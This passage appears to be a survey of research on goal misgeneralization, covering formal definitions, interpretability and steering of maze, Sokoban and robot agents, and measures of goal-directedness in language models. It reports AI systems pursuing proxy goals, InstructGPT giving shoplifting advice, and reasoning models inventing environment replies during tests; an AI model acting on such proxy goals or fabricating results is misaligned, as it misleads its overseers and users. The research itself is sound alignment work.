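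MacDermott and colleagues also allow for planners that avoid a goal as reliably as others pursue it, so their goal-directedness score does not distinguish a goal from its opposite, a problem that appealing to simplicity also failed to solve.

Knowing how the agent was trained makes some of these assumptions more credible. Training favours policies that earn a high reward, so it is unlikely to produce an agent that tries to avoid coins but always fails. But this doesn't help us distinguish an agent with the wrong goal from one with the right goal and a false belief about where coins are, because both earn full reward in training.

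### Capability as optimality under every shift

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define capability and goal misgeneralization without a list of planners. They describe the environment with a causal influence diagram, a graph with arrows from causes to effects and separate nodes for the agent's decision and its utility. They treat a distribution shift as an intervention that changes how some of the variables get their values. In CoinRun, moving the coin changes only the rule that sets the coin's position.

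An agent, in this framework, is a function that returns a policy for each possible shift. It is robustly capable on a set of shifts, relative to a utility function, if its policy is optimal for that utility function under every shift in the set. Let U be the training objective. The agent's goal misgeneralizes if

- it is robustly capable relative to U on the training distributions, and
- on the new distributions, it is robustly capable relative to some other utility function Ũ but does very badly by U.

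Friedl and colleagues call a training environment ambiguous between two goals, U and Ũ, if the same policies are optimal for both on every training distribution. Suppose an environment is ambiguous in this way, but under some other shift every policy that is optimal for Ũ does very badly by U. By their lemma, a training method that may produce any agent that is robustly capable relative to U in training may then produce one whose goal misgeneralizes.

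The proof uses an agent that is optimal for Ũ under every shift. Its policies are also optimal for U on the training distributions, because the environment is ambiguous, so the training method may produce this agent. Under the other shift, the agent performs very badly as measured by U. In CoinRun, U would reward reaching the coin, and Ũ would reward reaching the right-hand end of the level.

The lemma does not depend on games, and Friedl and colleagues apply it to an AI system that labels computer code as correct or incorrect. A human engineer supplies the training labels, all of which are right. The system might learn to give the correct label or the label the engineer would give. These two goals lead to different labels only when code contains errors too subtle for the engineer to notice, and the training data contain no such code.

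The lemma shows that training may produce a misgeneralizing agent, but it doesn't give the probability, since real training methods are more likely to find some solutions than others. It shows only that good performance in training isn't enough to ensure that the agent learns the intended goal.

The definition of goal misgeneralization is also too permissive, because Ũ can be any utility function, even a constant one, for which every policy is optimal. Like the formula by Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, it doesn't exclude an agent that walks into the first pit of every altered level. The lemma excludes constant functions but still allows a Ũ that rewards good play when the coin is at the end of the level and falling into a pit when the coin is elsewhere. As with the greedy pair, any failure can be counted as competence if the goal is chosen to fit the behaviour.

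But with a natural choice of Ũ, the definition is very strict. The CoinRun agent is not optimal for reaching the right-hand end, because it sometimes dies and doesn't avoid coins that would stop it from getting there. For other results, Friedl and colleagues use a version of capability that tolerates a limited loss of utility, which would suit trained agents better.

### What can an observer learn from a competent agent?

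Behaviour is much more informative if the observer can assume that the agent is competent. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent that adapts well to a large enough set of shifts must have learned a causal model of its environment. In almost all environments, an observer who knows the optimal policies for all these shifts can reconstruct how the variables that affect utility influence one another. If the agent loses a small amount of utility compared with the optimal policies, the reconstruction is approximate, and its error grows in proportion to the loss.

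The proof works by finding the points at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent has to say whether a patient is ill and scores 1 point for a correct answer. The observer mixes the usual patients with a group in which everyone is ill, and tells the agent the proportions. If the agent switches its answer from "healthy" to "ill" when the added group makes up 37.5% of the mixture, it must be treating 20% of the usual patients as ill, because

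0.375 + 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.5.

This calculation requires knowing how the agent scores its answers, and Richens and Everitt likewise assume that the utility function is known. If a correct "ill" were worth 2 points and a correct "healthy" 3, the agent should switch when 60% of the mixture is ill, and the same observation would imply a usual rate of 36%. We could also learn the scoring by mixing a group in which everyone is ill with one in which nobody is, but only if the agent's answers are optimal for some scoring rule. Amin and Singh's experiments rely on the same assumption of optimality.

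Richens and Everitt also show that a complete causal model is enough to find good policies for any other objective defined on the same variables. This gives some support to the idea that capability and goal are separate, since the knowledge an agent needs to pursue one goal under many shifts would also serve other goals. But that knowledge covers only what affects the agent's own utility, and the theorem doesn't show that the agent could use it to pursue a different goal.

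The theorem doesn't apply to agents playing platform games, because it covers only decisions that don't change the environment, such as predictions. It also requires good performance under interventions on every variable in the environment, which is far more than moving a coin. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to other decisions, and Friedl and colleagues cite a later paper that partly extends it.

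Usually an observer has seen the agent only in training and wants to predict what it will do after conditions change. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies this problem for an agent that maximizes a known utility and has a world model that correctly predicts the effect of every decision in training. Even under these generous assumptions, the observer may not be able to determine what the agent will do after the change.

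In one example, an AI system is trained to choose between treatments A and B. It then has to treat patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. In training, 40 out of 100 patients had that level naturally. The other 60 never had it, so two world models can agree on all the training data but disagree about those 60 patients once they take the drug.

| Successes per 100 patients taking the drug | Treatment A | Treatment B |
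|---|---|---|
| The 40 who already had that blood pressure | 40 | 20 |
| The other 60, in a world model that favours A | 40 | 0 |
| The other 60, in a world model that favours B | 0 | 60 |
| Total, in the model that favours A | 80 | 20 |
| Total, in the model that favours B | 40 | 80 |

If the model that favours A is true but the system has learned the other one, it will give everyone B, the worse treatment. Its goal is for patients to recover, and it made no avoidable mistake in training, but someone who saw only its choices might conclude that it had learned to prefer B.

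Bellot and colleagues work out when an observer can rule out a decision. The more often the new conditions occurred in training, the less the possible world models can differ. With the success rates in the table, the observer could be sure that the system would not choose B only if more than two thirds of the training patients had that blood pressure. Observing the agent in several environments narrows the range of possible models further. An observer who knows which variables will change, but not how they will change, cannot rule out any decision.

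In all of these cases, the observer knew the agent's goal. Bellot and colleagues also consider an agent that has learned a proxy for the utility its designers measure. In the medical example with a known utility, the agent's estimate of A's success rate minus B's could lie anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8. If the observer knows only that the proxy is satisfied at least 90% of the time when the measured outcome is good, the guaranteed range widens to between −0.64 and 0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the proxy relates to the measured outcome, the range is −1 to 1, and the agent's behaviour in training gives no information about which treatment it will choose.

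## Is there a goal inside the network, separate from the capabilities?

Many combinations of goal and skill can produce the same behaviour, so some researchers have looked for the goal inside the network. If goal and capability were separate in the network, an experimenter could change one part of it to send the agent to a different place without affecting how well it gets round walls and monsters. Changing another part would make the agent more or less skilful at reaching the same place. Several trained networks partly meet these two conditions, but the edits that redirect them often change what the agent perceives or plans, which is different from changing its goal.

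### An agent built from separate parts

In some agents the separation is there by design. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, use the example of PlaNet, an agent that learns three models:

- a state model, which estimates the current state sₜ from past observations and actions
- a transition model, p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁), which predicts the state that an action will lead to
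- a reward model, p(rₜ | sₜ), which predicts the reward in a state.

To choose an action, PlaNet generates many possible action sequences. It uses the transition model to predict where each would lead and the reward model to add up the reward along the way, then refines its plan.

An experimenter could give such an agent a new goal by replacing the reward model and keeping the other two. Ngo and colleagues use this design to explain why the two kinds of failure need different remedies. A better transition model would probably reduce capability failures, but if the reward model is biased, a better transition model could make goal misgeneralization worse, because the agent would plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

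Even in this kind of agent, the parts don't divide neatly into goal and capability. If the agent runs past a coin on a ledge in CoinRun, the fault could be in any of the three models.

| Faulty part | Mistake | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| State model | Does not register the coin | Disputed |
| Transition model | Predicts that the jump to the ledge will fail | Capability |
| Reward model | Predicts reward at the end wall and none at the coin | Goal |

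Someone can tell these cases apart by inspecting the three models, but not by watching the agent's moves. The reward model, though, can only score the states that the state model distinguishes. If the state model discards information about coins, a new reward model that values coins will have no effect.

The agents in the goal misgeneralization experiments are model-free, which means they learn which actions to take without an explicit model of their environment. Their networks have no part labelled "reward model". Ngo and colleagues therefore use a broader concept, in which a policy plans towards an internally represented goal if it consistently selects behaviours by predicting whether they will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. The outcomes, predictions and plans may all be implicit in the network's weights and activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input). They considered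 it an important open question how far existing model-free agents work like this.

### Two proxy goals in one trained system

PPO, the method used for the CoinRun agent, trains two outputs together. The actor chooses the moves, and the critic estimates how much reward is still to come. When a move leads to more reward than the critic estimated, training makes the actor more likely to repeat it. In the CoinRun agent, both draw on the same convolutional network, which processes the image. After training, only the actor determines what the agent does.

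Langosco and colleagues tested whether the actor and the critic had learned the same goal. The critic's estimates on 950 images barely depended on whether a coin was visible, but the critic gave much higher estimates at the end of the level than anywhere else. They also worked out which pixels affected the estimate most, and the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin.

In the levels with a passable end wall, the agent ran on through the wall all 114 times. An actor that shared the critic's proxy goal should have stopped at the wall or come back to it. In an episode the researchers present as typical, the critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just left of the wall, but the agent kept going.

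The actor's proxy goal was therefore to move right, while the critic's was to be at the wall. Langosco and colleagues call the actor's goal a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy", because the critic helped train the actor. The two goals could differ because touching the coin beside the wall ended the level. Training therefore never covered whether the actor should stop at the wall or how the critic should value positions beyond it.

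The actor's proxy is a better guide than the critic's to what the agent will do in a new level. It is debatable whether the critic has a goal, because it forecasts reward, and a wrong forecast looks more like a false belief. But if an engineer added a planner that steered the agent towards states where the critic predicts high reward, the agent would go to the wall and stay there, and the same forecast would serve as its goal. Whether part of a network represents a goal therefore depends on how the rest of the system uses it.

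The CoinRun agent may have no coin-seeking part to switch on. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) found signs that the internal state of PPO agents in CoinRun does not represent the coin at all (*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*). The maze agents are better subjects for this question because at least one of them clearly represents the cheese.

### Redirecting the mouse

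In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues examined a 3.5-million-parameter network from the cheese experiments. Langosco and colleagues had trained it with the cheese somewhere in the top right 5-by-5 corner.

Mini and colleagues first recorded the mouse's behaviour in 5,239 mazes where the cheese lay outside that corner and the mouse had to choose, at some square, between the paths to the cheese and the corner. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, and in the rest it either went to the corner or reached neither. Using three distances in the maze, the researchers could predict with 82.4% accuracy whether it would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. They conclude that the network has several goals and that the maze determines which one it pursues.

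The most useful of the three was the distance from the cheese to the top right square. Without it, accuracy fell to 75.9%. Another was the straight-line distance from the choice point to the cheese, which should not matter to a good navigator, since only the length of the path affects how soon it arrives. Mini and colleagues take its influence as a sign that seeing cheese nearby prompts the agent to pursue it. The evidence for this is rather weak, because leaving out that distance lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points.

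Next they looked about halfway through the network, where it represents the maze in 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations. They visually identified 11 channels with high activations at the position of the cheese. To test these channels, they replaced the activations in them with activations from other mazes. This changed the mouse's most likely move at the choice point in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly through the cheese's location, but they seem to carry some other information.

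In the best-known result, Mini and colleagues set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5 without retraining the network. The mouse often ignored the real cheese and went to the corresponding part of the maze. It still found its way around the walls.

They didn't report the share of mazes in which this worked. They removed the cheese, chose a target square, and measured the probability of each correct move on the shortest path to it. The geometric mean of these probabilities, averaged over all the squares in 13-by-13 mazes, was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. A mouse that picked at random among the five available actions would score 0.2. A score of 0.647 is far from full control. If each correct move had that probability, the mouse would follow a ten-step path without deviating only 1.3% of the time (0.647¹⁰), although a mouse that strays can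 turn back and still arrive.

The edit worked less well in larger mazes and for targets far from the route from the bottom left, where the mouse starts, to the top right corner. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, a post about the same experiments, describes the edit as reliable for targets in the upper right and less reliable elsewhere. When the researchers copied in activations from a maze with cheese at the bottom right, the mouse usually went to the top right anyway, so its old tendency to go there still affected its behavior during the edits. Placing real cheese on the target square redirected the mouse better than any edit did, which suggests that other parts of the network also track the cheese.

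The attraction to the corner could be adjusted partly on its own. Mini and colleagues calculated a "cheese vector", the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting it made moves towards the cheese much less likely. Adding a similar "top-right vector" made the mouse more likely to go to the corner, and the researchers could apply both changes at once. But adding the cheese vector didn't make the mouse more likely to go to the cheese, and subtracting the top-right vector didn't make it less likely to go to the corner. If either vector measured how strongly the network pursues a goal, one would expect adding it to strengthen that pursuit and subtracting it to weaken it.

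Mini and colleagues describe the network's goal representations as "redundant, distributed, and retargetable". Retargetability supports the idea of a separable goal, because the network used the same skills to navigate toward whichever destination the researchers chose. Redundancy and distribution count against there being a single goal component. No one part of this network does the job of PlaNet's reward model, and a researcher who edited one cheese-tracking part would leave others in place.

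### Did the edit change the goal or the map?

Channel 55 marks where the cheese is, and in PlaNet that information would belong to the state model. Changing that information is much like moving the cheese. A mouse does not acquire a new goal when it follows the cheese to a new place or when it is mistaken about where the cheese is.

Some of Mini and colleagues' own results favour this reading. Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese. A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of where it had been in the first. A vector that represented a desire for cheese should work wherever the cheese is.

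The single-activation edit therefore shows that the network stores a target's location in a form its navigation can use, so an experimenter can supply a different location. This is a narrower finding than a movable goal. The mouse's tendency to go to cheese, rather than away from it or to the nearest wall, may not be stored separately and could instead lie in the many weights that connect the cheese channels to the choice of move.

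Later in the same network, destination and route seem to be combined. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a student project from the ARENA training programme, found many channels in the last convolutional layer with clear meanings such as "you should go up" or "you should go left". These directions led to the cheese when it was in the training region, but often to the top right when it was elsewhere. The project suggests that the misgeneralization may be traceable to these channels. But a channel that gives the right direction at each square already takes the walls into account, so nobody could change the destination there and keep the route-finding.

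Work on robots distinguishes the two kinds of edit more explicitly. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) describes three ways to make a robot told to pick up a banana move towards an apple instead. The first changes which object the model treats as the target, the second changes where the model sees the target, and the third changes its internal estimate of the target's location. The arm heads for the apple in each case, but only the first edit changes the goal.

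### Plans inside a puzzle-playing network

More recent studies have found plans inside model-free agents. In Sokoban, a puzzle game, the player pushes boxes onto target squares and can easily get a box stuck for good. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a Sokoban agent whose network performs several rounds of computation before each move. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a property from a network's activations. For each square, the probes predicted from which direction the agent would next step onto it and in which direction the agent would next push a box off it. Together, these predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

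Bush and colleagues then built levels with a short and a long route, and edited the agent's activations so that its plan avoided the short one. An edit counted as successful only if the agent took the long route and still solved the level. Edits to the agent's own route succeeded in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer, and edits to a box's route in 56% to 81%. When the edits used vectors from untrained probes, the success rates were about 30% for the agent's route and 4% to 32% for a box's route.

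The agent kept its skill while following a route the researchers had chosen, and its goal of getting boxes onto targets stayed the same. Researchers can evidently edit a plan without changing the goal or the general ability to play.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out how a network of the same design builds its plans. They identified 59 of its 96 channels as "path channels", which store the future moves of the agent and the boxes. When they erased what these channels had stored from earlier steps, the solve rate dropped by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels.

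The weights between path channels extend a route square by square, forwards from a box and backwards from a target. Each extension follows how a move changes a position, so the weights serve as part of a transition model. Obstacles produce negative activations, which spread back along a route and erase it if it reaches a dead end. When two routes compete, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other.

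Taufeeque and colleagues used this knowledge to improve the agent's capability directly. When they multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4, the agent solved a 40-by-40 level, even though it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. This is the other half of the double test, since the agent became more capable while its goal stayed the same.

However, the same weights also contain a preference for short routes, which score higher because the agent loses 0.1 points for each step in Sokoban. PlaNet could represent this penalty in its reward model, but the Sokoban network has no comparable record of a route's length in the activations that decide between routes. The network extends every route by a few squares at a time, so the shorter one usually connects the box to the target first and is chosen. Taufeeque and colleagues exploited this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. The preference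 comes from the way the planner works, so removing it would require changing the planner.

The rest of the goal is easier to locate, because some channels mark the targets and the network builds routes backwards from them. But the path channels also act as a kind of value function, because the same activations represent a route and help determine whether it is chosen over other routes. Taufeeque and colleagues regard the network as a real example of a mesa-optimizer, a network that pursues a learned objective through an internal search. If they are right, even a network that searches for plans can lack a clear boundary between its goal and its planning ability.

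### Swapping one word in a robot's instructions

Redirection has worked best in an agent that receives its goal in words. In *Editing the Goal*, Perales Valdes and Garg (2026) studied π0.5, a robot policy that takes camera images and a written instruction, in simulation. In one scene, the robot was told to pick up the bowl on the stove, while another bowl stood on a wooden cabinet. The researchers left the instruction unchanged and replaced the network's internal features for "stove" with those for "wooden cabinet". They found these features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary.

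The robot then fetched the bowl from the cabinet in 20 out of 20 attempts, but never did so when random features were swapped instead. Across six scenes, the same kind of edit, which swapped 16 features per word in the earliest layer, succeeded in 8 to 20 out of 20 attempts per scene. In the study's main set of edits, when the robot failed to do the new task, it did the old one 89% of the time, so the edits rarely damaged its skill.

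Replacing the goal word's activations in the earliest layer is close to changing the word itself. The goal was harder to isolate in deeper layers because it spreads from that word into the network's representation of the scene. Replacing the goal word's activations alone worked up to layer 6 (of layers 0 to 17) when the instructions differed in an object's location, and up to layer 2 when they differed in which object to fetch. In later layers, the researchers also had to replace the activations for the rest of the instruction and the camera images, which worked up to layer 13.

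An instruction also gives the network an obvious input for its goal, which the CoinRun agent never had. Perales Valdes and Garg used only scenes where the robot usually failed without an instruction. In one set of tasks, it succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes with no instruction. Its training and the look of the scene guided it in those episodes, so there was no instruction word to swap. The goals that misgeneralize in CoinRun and the mazes are also of this kind.

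A successful edit can also mislead if it is too strong. With a different type of autoencoder, random edits sometimes redirected the robot in more than half of the attempts, but they were typically 16 to 54 times as large as the change caused by actually changing a word. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, found a similar problem in two language models. Steering vectors at a natural scale had little effect, and those that worked were 77 and 26 times as large as the typical natural change. Shih and colleagues conclude that steering can produce the intended output without recreating the computation that normally produces it.

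This objection may apply to the mouse, since Mini and colleagues chose +5.5 by trying different values on one maze. It has less force for the robot, which switched tasks in 5 to 9 out of 10 attempts when Perales Valdes and Garg added the average difference between the two words without rescaling it.

### Can a probe detect a goal?

Other researchers try to read goals from a network without changing it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that probes of a grid-world agent's activations can recover the agent's position, the location of its goal and several of its planned moves. The activations contained broader spatial information and longer plans before the agent reasoned in text, and were more focused on the next move afterwards.

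An experimenter trains a probe for the goal's location by labeling one square as the goal. If the probe succeeds, the network represents that square's location, but the agent may not be trying to reach it. A probe for cheese would probably work on Mini and colleagues' mouse even in mazes where the mouse runs to the corner, because 11 of the network's channels track the cheese.

Xu and Rivera tried to detect goal-directedness in general by training a classifier on the activations of networks that had learned from either sparse or dense training signals. They labeled the networks trained on sparse signals as goal-directed. Rajcic and Søgaard object to the assumption behind these labels. If sparse training doesn't reliably indicate that a network has a goal, even an accurate classifier will detect the effects of sparse training rather than goal-directedness.

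They also object that different networks may implement the same goal in completely different ways, so a probe trained on some may not work on others. And they argue that a goal may lie partly outside the agent. A mouse that has learned to look for something yellow can be searching for cheese without representing cheese as such. The agent that went to the yellow gem is a similar case.

To show how serious the first problem is, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This result is a reason for caution about reading goals from raw weights, but it applies less to the studies above, which read activations, usually within a single network, and checked many of their findings by editing those activations.

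Bush and colleagues trained their probes on what the agent later did, so they didn't have to label a goal. Such probes can still rely on the wrong parts of the network. Taufeeque and colleagues found that earlier Sokoban probes relied partly on channels that only correlated with the plan. Editing the channels they had identified changed the agent's next action as intended 53% of the time, compared with 21% for edits made using a probe.

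A goal can also have a short description without being a distinct part of the network. Brown and Young explained their maze agents' preferences with a model that uses ten numbers per agent, although each agent's network has 4.8 million parameters. They fitted the model to agents with one stage of training, and it also predicted the preferences of agents with two. But they derived the ten numbers by simulating each agent's training history, without looking at its activations. A network could behave as the model predicts even if it stored none of those numbers.

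## Can capability and goal be measured separately in language models?

In 2022, Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt about a computer that evaluates expressions such as j + o − 6 and asks the user for the value of any unknown. The prompt included ten worked examples, each with exactly two unknowns. When the researchers entered 6 + 2, Gopher asked "What's 6?" After they replied "6", it correctly answered 8.

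Gopher could evidently do the sum. Shah and colleagues ran 100 randomly generated prompts for each number of unknowns from zero to three. With one or three unknowns, Gopher generally asked for the values it needed, but with none it still asked a question before answering. They describe its misgeneralized goal as querying the user at least once. The transcripts also contain the opposite failure, in which Gopher asked the right question but got the sum wrong. Given 6 + u, it asked for u, was told −4, and answered −4 instead of 2.

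The example is outdated, since current models add 6 and 2 without asking what 6 is. It is still useful because the two failures are easy to tell apart, which they rarely are in language models.

### Goals from several places, and uneven abilities

The CoinRun agent acquired its goal in training and kept it in every level, whereas Gopher's goal came from the prompt, and a different prompt would have given the same network a different goal. Even a single prompt can point to two goals. The instructions in Gopher's prompt mentioned expressions with "zero or more unknown variables", which includes 6 + 2, but every example in the prompt began with a question.

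Fine-tuning adds further goals, and it can be unclear what they were meant to be. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless. The model still gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Perhaps it had learned to be informative because its training contained few harmful questions. But during training its raters were told to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred answers like this one. If so, the example would not be goal misgeneralization, because the model was doing what its training rewarded.

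Abilities are also harder to judge in language models. An agent crossing a maze uses much the same skills wherever it is going, but a language model may be good at arithmetic, even better at writing and poor at planning. If it fails a task that needs all three, it may lack one of them, or it may have them all and not use them fully.

### Comparing what a model does with what it could do

Everitt and colleagues tackle this last ambiguity by testing the abilities one at a time. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Let π be the model's policy, R its total reward on a task, and Π_c the set of policies with the model's level c of the relevant capabilities. A baseline policy π₀ acts at random. Capability-conditioned goal-directedness is

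GD = (E[R_π] − E[R_π₀]) / (max E[R_π′] − E[R_π₀]),

where E is an average over many attempts and the maximum is over all policies π′ in Π_c. A model that gets everything out of its abilities scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores 0. A negative score means worse than chance. A score above 1 means that the researchers underestimated the model's abilities.

The difficult term is the maximum, since nobody can observe a model making full use of its abilities. Everitt and colleagues estimate it by simulation. In one of their tasks, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, and can request as many noisy measurements of each block as it likes. The simulation works as follows:

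1. In a separate test, ask the model only to estimate the height of a block, and record its errors.
2. Take a set of blocks from the tower task and add one of these errors to each true height.
3. Pick the two blocks that now seem tallest and record their true combined height.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the average.

Suppose we have four blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall. A tower of two random blocks is 15 cm tall on average, and a tower of the two tallest is 17 cm on average. The results for the three models below are invented.

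| Model | Average tower built | Simulated tower with full use of measured ability | GD |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16.2 cm | 16.8 cm | 0.67 |
| B | 16.0 cm | 16.0 cm | 1.00 |
| C | 16.2 cm | 16.2 cm | 1.00 |

Model A scores (16.2 − 15)/(16.8 − 15), or 0.67. It builds taller towers than B but is less goal-directed, because B estimates height poorly and does as well as those estimates allow. This is an advantage over MEG, under which a clumsy agent scored lower than a skilled one with the same goal.

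### Eight models and some wooden blocks

Everitt and colleagues used four tasks, each with three, four or five simulated blocks. One was to build the tall tower. In another, the models had to divide blocks of known height into two towers, making the lower one as high as possible. A third task also required them to build the two towers, while random actions replaced 20% of their own and Wikipedia excerpts sometimes interrupted them. The last task combined everything, including measuring the blocks. The separate tests covered estimating heights, thinking of arrangements, evaluating them, choosing the best and building a given arrangement.

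The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness, but most models fell short of it, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without taking more. One of its readings was 11.32 cm, although no block was taller than 10 cm.

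The goal-directedness score didn't depend only on performance. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a given arrangement, but when they also had to plan the arrangement, they did no better than the other models, which lowered their scores. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made mistakes on that task too, but about as many as expected from their results on the separate tasks, so they scored very high.

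A long conversation can itself make a language model less accurate, and this might have explained the shortfall. To check, the researchers led the Gemini models through the subtasks one by one in a single conversation. Performance was generally better than when the same models tackled the whole task, so length was not the full explanation. (Gemini 1.5 Flash was an exception in some settings.)

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The ranking was also similar, with some exceptions among the Gemini models, in a test of whether they would rebuild a tower that kept falling down. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better at building tall towers when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, it performed well below what its measured ability would have allowed.

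All eight models have since been superseded, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. Everitt and colleagues also tried reasoning models, but these often made up the environment's replies instead of waiting for the real ones, which made systematic testing difficult.

### Is the measured ability really an ability?

The method assumes that a large task divides into independent subtasks and that the model understands how they fit together. If knowing when to stop measuring and start building is a separate skill, no subtask tests it, and a model that lacks it will look unmotivated. Everitt and colleagues read the logs and found that the models nearly always had the right idea, though some needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best.

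Another assumption, that small tasks require less goal-directedness than large ones, is doubtful for the height test. The measurement noise has a standard deviation of 10% of a block's height, so for an 8 cm block a single reading is typically off by about 0.8 cm and the average of 16 readings by about 0.2 cm. Any model that can take an average could therefore reach any accuracy by taking enough readings. Its actual accuracy depends largely on when it stops measuring, and Everitt and colleagues use the number of readings in this test as an alternative measure of goal-directedness.

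GD detects a drop in effort between the small task and the large one, but it does not detect a lack of effort common to both. Suppose model C in the table has the same underlying skills as A but takes few measurements even when its only task is to estimate a height. The simulation then treats the resulting errors as the limit of C's ability, and C gets a perfect score for building exactly the same towers as A.

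A low score may also mean that the model is pursuing a different goal. The method scores a model only against the goal in the prompt, but developers may have fine-tuned the model to keep its answers short or to finish promptly. Such a model might stop measuring because it is pursuing one of those other goals well. Everitt and colleagues compare this to people and animals, who weigh an explicit goal against background goals such as saving energy.

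### When more of something stops helping

Researchers can measure a model's propensities directly instead of inferring them from a shortfall in performance. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) distinguish capabilities from propensities, which are systematic tendencies such as caution or bias. They start from item response theory, the statistics behind many school tests, in which the probability of answering a question correctly rises with ability. But a model can have too much of a propensity as well as too little.

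One of their questions offers $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, or a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5. A very cautious model takes the $10 and a reckless one goes for the $500, so only a model with moderate caution chooses well. If θ is the strength of the tendency and the ideal band runs from l to u, the probability of success is

P = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

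The number a controls how sharply success falls off at the edges of the band, and A scales the curve so that it reaches 1 in the middle. If the upper limit u goes to infinity, the last factor becomes 1 and the formula becomes the usual one for a capability, which this framework defines as a trait that a model can't have too much of.

Under this criterion, whether a trait counts as a capability or a propensity depends on the task. When measurements carry no penalty, more willingness to keep measuring never makes a tower shorter, so it would count as a capability. If each measurement carried a penalty, the same willingness would have an ideal band and count as a propensity.

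Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used system prompts to push twelve models in either direction on four propensities: caution about risk, introversion, preference for red or blue, and readiness to answer beyond their knowledge. In most cases the measured propensity followed the prompt closely, with a correlation of 0.9 or more. The exceptions included Nemotron on introversion, where the correlation was only 0.12.

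They then trained classifiers to predict which questions a model would get right. One version used ratings of how much each question demanded various capabilities, and another also used ratings of which propensities the question favoured. They compared the two by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a question the model gets right above one it gets wrong, where guessing scores 0.5. On 360 questions, half of them unanswerable from the text supplied, adding the rating for the propensity to answer beyond one's knowledge raised the average AUROC by a little under 0.02.

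A harder test used six existing benchmarks that weren't designed around propensities. When the classifier had to predict results on a benchmark it hadn't seen, adding the propensity ratings raised AUROC by 0.019 on average across twelve models (p = 0.0068), with an improvement for ten of them. On new questions from familiar benchmarks, the gain was only 0.0015, indistinguishable from zero. Propensities therefore seem to add a little predictive power beyond capabilities. The authors expect them to matter more in long tasks where models act as agents. Preferring red to blue or being cautious is narrower than pursuing a goal, so the result is only indirect evidence about goals.

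### Working out what the user wants

A language model can also do competent work on the wrong task because it misunderstood the request. In *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, Dai, He and colleagues (2026) distinguish identifying the task a user intends, which they call "task alignment", from being able to carry it out. This sense of alignment is much narrower than having the right values. A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent can't observe everything that matters, in this case the user's real intention.

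In the tests, a simulated user begins with a vague request such as "I need something to keep him busy", when the intended product is a toy excavator. The model may ask questions for up to 15 turns before committing. After each turn, it ranks 15 candidate tasks, only one of them correct, in a separate conversation. The tasks come from shopping, professional work (the GDPval benchmark) and computing (Terminal-Bench).

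With vague requests, on average 14 models put the right task first in 22% of cases for shopping, 28% for GDPval and 32% for Terminal-Bench, compared with about 7% for guessing. When the user began with a detailed request, the averages rose to 88% for GDPval and 78% for Terminal-Bench, but only to 28% for shopping.

Dai and colleagues tested whether task alignment is just a by-product of general ability by comparing it with each model's score on fully specified tasks. All the models shopped well when told what to look for, scoring between 81% and 88%. But their average ranking of the right product ranged from 0.28 to 0.81, where 0 is last place and 1 is first.

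On the other two benchmarks, capability varied more and explained 43% of the variance between models in this ranking on GDPval and 50% on Terminal-Bench. On both, consistent differences between models unrelated to the capability score explained a further 39%. When the researchers resampled their data, this component came out below zero 1.7% of the time for Terminal-Bench and 5.5% for GDPval, so the evidence for it is reasonably good on Terminal-Bench and borderline on GDPval. Fourteen models is also a small sample, especially since five are from the Qwen family and three from the GPT family.

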